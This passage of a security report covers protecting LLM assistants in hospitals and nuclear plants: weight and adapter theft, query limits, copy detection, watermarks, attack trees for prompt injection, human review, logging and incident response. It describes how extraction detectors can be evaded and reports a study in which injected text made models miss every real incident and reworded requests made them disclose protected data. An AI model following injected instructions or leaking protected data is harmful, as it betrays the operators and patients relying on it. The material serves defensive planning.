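An administrator can also expose a model by mistake. Serving software often relies on another program to check users' identities, so anyone who finds the server on the internet may be able to use the model. On a closed network, the same mistake lets an employee connect directly to the serving software and bypass the chat window's log-in, question limits and records. Direct access doesn't expose the weight files, but it makes the model easier to imitate and leaves less evidence. Firewall rules like Bonn's can prevent this by accepting connections only from the chat software.

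#### How much a thief has to carry

The weights of Hokkaido's model fill 595 gigabytes. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 595 × 8 = 4,760 seconds, or about 80 minutes. The transfer would look very unusual to anyone monitoring the server's traffic, because the server normally sends out only short answers.

A small adapter is much easier to take. It leaves the base model's weights W alone and stores a correction to them as the product of two thin tables of numbers, B and A:

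W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter holds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. At that ratio, the adapter for a whole 140-gigabyte model would be about 1.1 gigabytes and would cross the same connection in nine seconds.

A thief can download the public base model for free and needs to steal only the adapter, which the plant made itself. An alarm for very large transfers would miss the adapter because it is a much smaller file.

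### Limiting and watching the questions

A limit on questions slows down imitation. The time an attacker needs is

days = questions needed / (accounts × questions allowed per account per day)

An account limited to 100 questions a day would take 480 days to ask 48,000 questions but only ten days to ask 1,000. Few staff would notice the limit, since Saint-Luc's users averaged about 15 conversations each in roughly six months.

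Commercial services struggle to enforce limits because attackers open many accounts. Anthropic traced the three campaigns it reported in February to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. After it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group. A hospital gives each account to an employee it knows, so an attacker there can't create thousands more, and the same limit should work better than it does on a public service.

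Detecting copiers from the content of their questions is less dependable. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar questions on a few valuable subjects, and for accounts that act together. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors recognised questions that one copying method had generated from templates and follow-ups, but questions drawn from an existing collection looked much like ordinary use. An employee who asks natural questions would probably get past such a detector, so an alarm based on how many questions each person asks may be more useful.

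Determined attackers also move to easier targets. In its September report, Anthropic describes how Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model after new safeguards made the model's answers less useful. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Giving copiers less to learn from

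An institution can withhold token probabilities. If the assistant answers "18 months", the text gives only that answer. The probabilities might show 18 months at 70% and 24 months at 20%, which reveals much more about the model to someone trying to copy it. Withholding them makes it harder to recover parameters as Carlini's team did, and staff rarely need them. It doesn't prevent imitation, since the benchmark team, like Jahan and Sun, used only the text of the answers. The institution may want the probabilities for its own memorisation tests, so it could restrict them to administrators.

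Some defences make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers. Liu's team tested three methods of altering answers. One method worsened one type of imitation but had little effect on two other types. Another reduced performance more consistently, but only modestly.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a trap that uses decoy knowledge. Its tests use GPT-4.1 as a medical, financial or legal assistant, with attackers who ask between 100 and 2,000 questions. The tests also measure how often the detector flags a question by mistake.

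Whether a hospital could use such a defence would depend on that error rate. A physician researching a rare disease may ask many similar questions in an afternoon, much as someone copying the model would. If the detector flags the physician by mistake, the assistant gives deliberately degraded information to someone treating a patient. Protecting a fine-tuned model from imitation isn't worth that risk, so a hospital should instead block a suspicious account or have someone call the account's owner.

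### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words a model produces. If somebody trains an imitation on watermarked answers, the imitation may pick up the pattern, and the owner can test for it. A fingerprint test leaves the model's answers unchanged. The owner asks a suspect model a set of probe questions and checks whether its responses are closer to the original's than those of unrelated models are.

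Both can support a claim that someone copied a model, but neither prevents the copying. The owner also has to find the suspect model and query it, which is impossible if the thief keeps it on a private server.

These methods performed poorly in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks on imitations of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. One often left no detectable signal, and another sometimes produced a weaker signal in imitations trained on watermarked answers than in those trained on ordinary answers. The fingerprint test identified imitations made by one copying method but did not consistently give other imitations higher scores than unrelated models. An institution relying on this test could miss a real copy or accuse an innocent company.

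Removing a watermark can make the copied model worse. When researchers translated watermarked answers into French and back before training a copy on them, the signal from one watermark weakened, but the copy's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 48.6%. The similarity of its answers to the original model's fell from 0.377 to 0.088.

A fingerprint should work better on stolen weights than on an imitation, because a stolen model behaves exactly like the original until somebody alters it. The benchmark tested only imitations. A plant whose assistant is built on a public base model would also have to choose probes that reveal its own fine-tuning, since every other model built on the same base will share much of its behaviour.

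### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypted storage protects weights on a stolen disk or a lost backup, provided the thief doesn't also get the key. It gives little protection against an intruder on a running server, because ordinary serving software has to decrypt the weights to use them.

While a model is running, its weights and the patient records it is reading are in the computer's memory, where an administrator or an intruder with enough control could copy them. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) calls this the "data-in-use" gap and proposes closing it with confidential computing. The processor keeps memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside a protected area that the operating system and administrators can't read.

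The hardware can also prove which software it is running, a process called remote attestation. A hospital could keep the model's decryption key on a separate machine that releases the key only after this check. Someone who copied the encrypted weight file to another computer could then not run the model.

Amanna and Shinde work for Google Cloud and designed their system for its servers. They base their case on how the hardware is meant to work and on past breaches in healthcare. They write that the protected area resists even physical attacks. This is a strong claim, and a buyer should check it against published attacks on the specific processor. They also describe the protected area as part of the main processor, but large language models run mostly on graphics processors, whose memory needs the same protection.

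Confidential computing is most useful to a hospital that rents servers or doesn't fully trust its system administrators. It doesn't prevent imitation, because an employee with a valid account still gets the same answers. A flaw in the serving software may also remain dangerous, because that software runs inside the protected area with the weights.

### Who can reach the files

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) matches defences to the attacker's access. It lists query limits and the detection of unusual use as defences against people who can ask the model many questions. For insiders with privileged access, it lists access controls, audit logs, approval procedures, management of encryption keys and separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone.

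In the invented plant, one administrator could manage the server while another controls the decryption keys, so copying a usable model would require both. The plant could also store its audit logs on a machine where neither administrator can alter them. Employees don't need to open the weight files to use the assistant, so the plant can deny almost everyone access to those files without making the assistant less useful.

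These restrictions have to cover every copy of the model. Training usually leaves intermediate versions behind, and engineers may keep others on test machines or in backups. An early version of the plant's fine-tuned model could have most of the final version's skill and contain some of the same confidential text. A forgotten copy on an engineer's workstation may also be easier to steal than the one on the guarded server.

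## Assessing and protecting a whole deployment

No hospital or nuclear plant can adopt every defence at once, so each has to decide which weaknesses to fix first. It can't decide this by testing the model alone, because an attack may depend on a stolen password and a badly chosen permission as well as a model that follows the wrong instructions. Removing any one of these could be enough to stop the attack. Security engineers often draw these dependencies as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways of reaching it on the branches below.

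### An attack tree for a hospital assistant

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew three attack trees for a typical healthcare assistant, one each for interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access to those records. The assistant has a web application, a store of patient records, a language model, and outside resources such as translators and medical databases. A program called the orchestrator connects these parts by planning tasks, calling tools and keeping the memory of each conversation.

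Most branches combine preconditions, which are things that must already have gone wrong, with an execution step, which is the attack itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi scored how easy each step is with a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual ten-point scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent how close the attacker must get, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a legitimate user must act. Each has a preset value, which is higher when the attack is easier. A simple attack over a network that needs no account and no help from a user gets the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

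To interfere with treatment through prompt injection, the attacker in this tree first gains control of what reaches the model. The attacker can do this in five ways: infect a user's computer (3.89), steal a log-in (2.84), misuse a legitimate account (2.84), intercept web traffic (2.22) or steal a software key (2.07). Because the attacker can choose the easiest, this stage gets the highest score, 3.89. Delivering the hostile prompt also scores 3.89. The whole path gets the lower of the two stage scores, also 3.89.

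The calculation includes impact only once, at the goal. A serious corruption of medical advice adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, bringing the total to 7.49, which is rounded up to 7.5 out of 10.

Taking the lower score is simpler than multiplying the chances of completing each step, but it gives a path with two hard steps the same score as a path with one, even though an attacker is less likely to complete two hard steps.

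### One weak log-in, three goals

Weak authentication (poor checks on who is connecting) is a precondition in ten of the 15 scored branches across the three trees. An attacker who takes over a physician's session can change the advice the assistant gives and read any patient-record text the session holds. Someone who can connect without proper checks can also send so many requests that nobody can use the assistant.

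Fixing a shared weakness is therefore a sensible place to start, but it may not lower the scores by itself. All seven branches in the tree for disrupted access list poor authentication as one of several alternative preconditions. Another is an input channel with no limit on requests, which also scores 3.89. If the hospital fixes only authentication, the attacker can use the unlimited channel, and all seven scores stay the same.

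### What each fix achieves

Nagaraja and Bahsi recalculated the prompt-injection path with different defences in place. They rated the effort each defence requires from 1 (a minor change to settings) to 4 (a major programme with lasting work for staff).

| Defences | Gaining control of the input | Delivering the hostile prompt | Whole path | Severity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
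| Tie sessions to approved computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect against all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five ways in, and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Tying sessions to approved computers makes an infected computer much less useful to an attacker, but the attacker can steal a log-in instead. Protecting against all five ways in works better, and it also lowers the score for delivering the prompt, because the method rates that step as complicated once most of them are complicated.

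Human approval is the most expensive defence in the table, and it doesn't improve the score once the hospital has protected all five ways in. By the same arithmetic, adding it to cleaned and marked input would lower the path's score from 2.22 to 1.62. In this model, approval therefore helps most where the log-ins and computers are still weak.

Nagaraja and Bahsi took the ratings for each step from known flaws in other software that seemed similar, not from attacks on a real assistant. Thirteen of the 15 branches score exactly 7.5, partly because they assumed that most attackers could reach the system over a network and that no defences were in place. They present the scores mainly as a way to compare defences, and a hospital should not treat two risks as equal just because both score 7.5.

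The prompt-injection path has a more serious gap for an assistant that reads outside documents. All five of its preconditions involve compromising or misusing an account, a computer, a key or a connection, but an attacker can send a discharge letter containing malicious instructions without doing any of this. Stronger log-ins would therefore improve the score without stopping an attack like EchoLeak.

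### Assigning the work

An attack tree helps a hospital decide what to fix, but someone also has to be responsible for fixing it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that divides the work among developers, hospital IT security, clinical governance committees and clinicians.

Before installation, developers document where the training data and base model came from, and IT security checks those records and tests the model for backdoors. The governance committee examines how well the model reasons about realistic cases and handles unsafe requests. If a model passes the earlier checks but fails a later one, Goh and colleagues want the hospital to keep it out of use and also investigate it as a possible attack. A model that passes everything starts with a narrow, clearly defined job.

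Once the assistant is installed, each request goes through four layers of protection. The hospital verifies the user and limits the number of requests, software screens the input, further checks restrict what the model can do, and a clinician approves important actions. For example, the assistant could draft discharge instructions and prepare a medication change, but a clinician would have to approve the change before it entered the record.

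This division of work is useful because it shows which jobs nobody has taken on. The framework is an argument based on other people's experiments, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals need to test it in practice. They expect questions about multi-step clinical reasoning to expose a corrupted model better than exam questions do, but offer no experiment to support this. Their instruction to test for backdoors would also be hard for a hospital IT department to follow, because the available scanners are unreliable on large models.

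Their checklist covers the origin of training data but has no item for approving the documents an assistant searches. It requires screening imported documents for hostile instructions, but a forged report may not contain any.

### An earlier model from the power grid

*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) takes a simpler approach for electricity companies, describing two kinds of attacker. An outsider can change text that the model reads but can't see its answer, while someone with access can ask questions and read the replies.

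They then simulated both attacks on five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. In one test, the models had to decide whether each of 423 news messages described an incident at a renewable energy site. Without an attack, they were right 89% to 94% of the time. When the outsider added text telling them to answer "no", all five missed every real incident. Their accuracy was still 52.2%, because that share of the messages described no incident, so a company that monitored only accuracy would have underestimated the failure.

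In the other test, the models had instructions to summarise electricity data without revealing the details. Each refused 100 direct requests for the data, then disclosed all of it in all 100 trials when the researchers reworded the request.

Only this one of the three system-level studies tested its attacks. However, its models are now old, and its simulated assistants had no document search or permission checks. In the second test, the data was already in the model's context and only an instruction protected it, a design institutions should avoid anyway. The study is mainly of historical interest, though its two attackers closely match the outsider and the employee who threaten a document assistant today.

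### What official guidance asks for

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C advises institutions to plan for prompt injection as a risk that no product can remove. Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model can't enforce that separation. He therefore recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and suggests that institutions may have to avoid language models where they can't accept the remaining risk.

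The post includes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the invented plant, an assistant reading a contractor's report could not email restricted files or draft work orders. If the plant applied the rule to documents as well, the assistant could not open the restricted analysis that explains why the pump seal failed. The rule is easier to apply to tools than to a search that has to combine documents from different people.

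In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries address operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They place the models mostly on business networks, working with data exported from the control network. They prefer the control network to send that data out without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in.

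This advice is voluntary, and much of it suits a plant's document assistant. The agencies tell operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run on-premises, where its models come from, and whether the operator can switch off its AI features. But they also advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outside companies. Followed strictly, that would rule out most of the uses the Nordic nuclear operators plan, since nearly all of them need classified documents. Running the model on-premises addresses part of the concern, but the agencies don't explain how much sensitive data an operator may then give it.

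The US standards institute, NIST, has concentrated on terminology. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them, to establish a common language for later standards and practice guides. The guidelines are voluntary and intended mainly for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

NIST has also planned more practical documents, including a set of security controls for organisations that adapt and use language-model assistants. In January 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), listed only the taxonomy among its publications.

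El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, argue that no mature regulatory framework yet covers AI that works with networked industrial sensors in nuclear plants. They suggest that operators combine guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency with general standards for industrial security and AI management. Their paper, written for a Vienna think tank, is about sensors and does not test document assistants, but its warning about backdoors in downloaded models applies to those assistants too.

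These recommendations conflict in places. Goh and colleagues recommend screening all inputs for known attack patterns, while David C warns that attackers can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. A hospital can still use a screen to stop careless attacks, as long as it doesn't give the assistant more freedom as a result. Neither David C nor CISA explains how an assistant should search a collection that only some of the assistant's users may read in full, which is the main problem for many internal assistants.

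### What a human reviewer can catch

Goh and colleagues call human approval the most critical of their four layers, and CISA recommends keeping people involved in important decisions. How much human review helps depends on what the reviewer can see. An engineer who sees that a draft email is addressed to an unfamiliar contractor can refuse to send it. An engineer who opens the cited procedure can also see that the assistant wrote 36 months for the pump seal when the procedure gives 18.

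If the assistant cites a forged report, however, opening the source seems to confirm the wrong answer. The engineer would have to compare the report with the approved procedure to catch the error. A missing warning is also hard to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Approval can't stop a leak like EchoLeak, in which data leaves while the browser loads an image, before anyone has something to approve.

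Reviewers must also actually check. The chance that review stops a visible error is

P(stopped) = P(checked) × P(noticed, once checked)

If nurses check one answer in five and notice 90% of the errors in those they check, review stops 18% of errors (0.2 × 0.9). Training them to notice every error would raise this only to 20%, while getting them to check half the answers would raise it to 45%. The attack tree doesn't account for how often reviewers check, because Nagaraja and Bahsi give human approval credit for adding a step, whether or not the reviewer reads anything.

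Some employees of the Nordic nuclear operators raised this concern in interviews with Sütfeld and Thore. They worried about automation-induced complacency, in which people supervising an automated system become careless and rely on it too much. Their comments are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern safety-critical uses, not searching documents in an office.

Sütfeld and Thore take the concern seriously because problems between people and automated systems have contributed to severe nuclear accidents. They cite studies of complacency in intensive care, aviation, shipping and partly automated cars, but consider the research too limited given the problem's importance. Those studies make the risk plausible for a document assistant, but they don't measure how often a particular hospital's nurses would accept a wrong answer.

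Before relying on staff to catch the assistant's mistakes, a hospital could measure how often they do. It could give staff invented cases, include some wrong answers with convincing citations, and count how many of those answers they accept. A second group should work through the same cases with ordinary document search, because people also make mistakes without AI. The test should use realistic time pressure, since a nurse will check more on a quiet afternoon than during a busy shift.

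CISA warns that staff who rely too heavily on an AI system may also forget how to work without it. It recommends training them to check the system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor. Staff using a document assistant could check its answers against the approved procedure. The plant could require this for a few kinds of answer, such as limits, doses and maintenance intervals, which would be more realistic than asking staff to check everything.

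### Logging

Nagaraja and Bahsi give logging no credit in their scores because it doesn't make an attack harder. Logging can still limit the damage by helping staff notice an attack and find out what it reached.

David C suggests that institutions may need to record the model's full input and output, and its tool use. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An assistant that keeps trying and failing to send email without permission may be reading a hostile document. Goh and colleagues also want hospitals to log every blocked request.

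CISA recommends logging the AI system under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. If the plant's assistant opens 400 files using an engineer's account, someone reading an ordinary log may conclude that the engineer opened them. Recording both identities shows who questioned the assistant and which program opened the files, which protects the engineer from a false accusation.

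Detailed logs are also sensitive, so a hospital may have to delete them early. Bonn's 30-day limit on keeping chats is shorter than the 12 weeks or more that one of the ReLeak flaws stayed open. By the time a hospital learned of such a flaw, most of the relevant chats would be gone. The hospital could delete the text after 30 days but keep a smaller record for longer, listing which documents each answer used and which tools ran. Even that record may reveal which patients someone asked about, so it needs strict access controls too.

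### Responding to an incident

Suppose the invented plant's assistant drafts an unrequested email with a restricted procedure attached. The employee who sees it needs to know whom to call, and whoever answers, day or night, needs the authority to switch off part of the assistant. CISA recommends that institutions update their existing response plans to cover attacks on AI systems and failures of them, and to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

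Staff should save the logs before changing anything that might erase them. What they do next depends on the likely cause:

| Likely cause | Immediate step | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a document | Switch off email and work orders | Remove the document and any summaries or stored answers made from it |
| A false document | Warn everyone who received the answer | Remove the document and check others from the same sender |
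| A wrong permission | Take the folder out of the search | Correct the permission and clear stored answers |
| A tampered model | Stop the whole assistant | Reinstall a trusted copy and check its hash |

If the plant doesn't yet know the cause, switching off the tools is a reasonable start, because it prevents further actions while still letting staff search documents. If the assistant may be showing people documents they aren't cleared to read, the plant has to turn off document search as well.

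Before restarting the assistant, staff should repeat the question that caused the problem, using dummy data where possible. They should also run the plant's usual tests, since removing a document or tightening a permission can break legitimate answers. If the assistant disclosed a password or access key, the plant also has to replace it.

### Going back to ordinary search

An institution can switch off the assistant more easily if its staff can work without it. CISA recommends deciding in advance when to return to a system without AI, for example when performance falls below a set threshold. For a document assistant, that system can be keyword search in the institution's existing document software.

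Most office work can tolerate shutting down a compromised assistant. Diablo Canyon's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records, or roughly 290 hours a week. Even if an assistant had eliminated all of that work, a week without it would add back only about 290 hours. That is inconvenient, but much less serious than leaving a compromised assistant running.

A fallback can also lower the risk scores in the attack tree. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat disrupted access to patient records as a severe loss. If physicians can still open the records through another system, the hospital might reasonably rate the loss of the assistant as minor. CVSS gives a minor loss a value of 0.22, compared with 0.56 for a severe one, which would lower a typical score in that tree from 7.5 to 5.3. Protecting against all five ways in lowered the prompt injection score by the same amount.

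Ordinary search can serve as a backup only if it and the assistant can fail separately. If they share a server or log-in, the same attack could disable both. The search also needs its own permission checks, because an emergency search that ignores clearance would also leak restricted documents. Staff need practice as well, and the plant could run for a day without the assistant a few times a year to check whether they can still find the procedures they need.

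Ordinary search will still find a forged report if nobody has removed it. But it shows the engineer a list of documents instead of a finished answer, so the contractor's report and the approved procedure can appear side by side, with their authors, dates and revision numbers.
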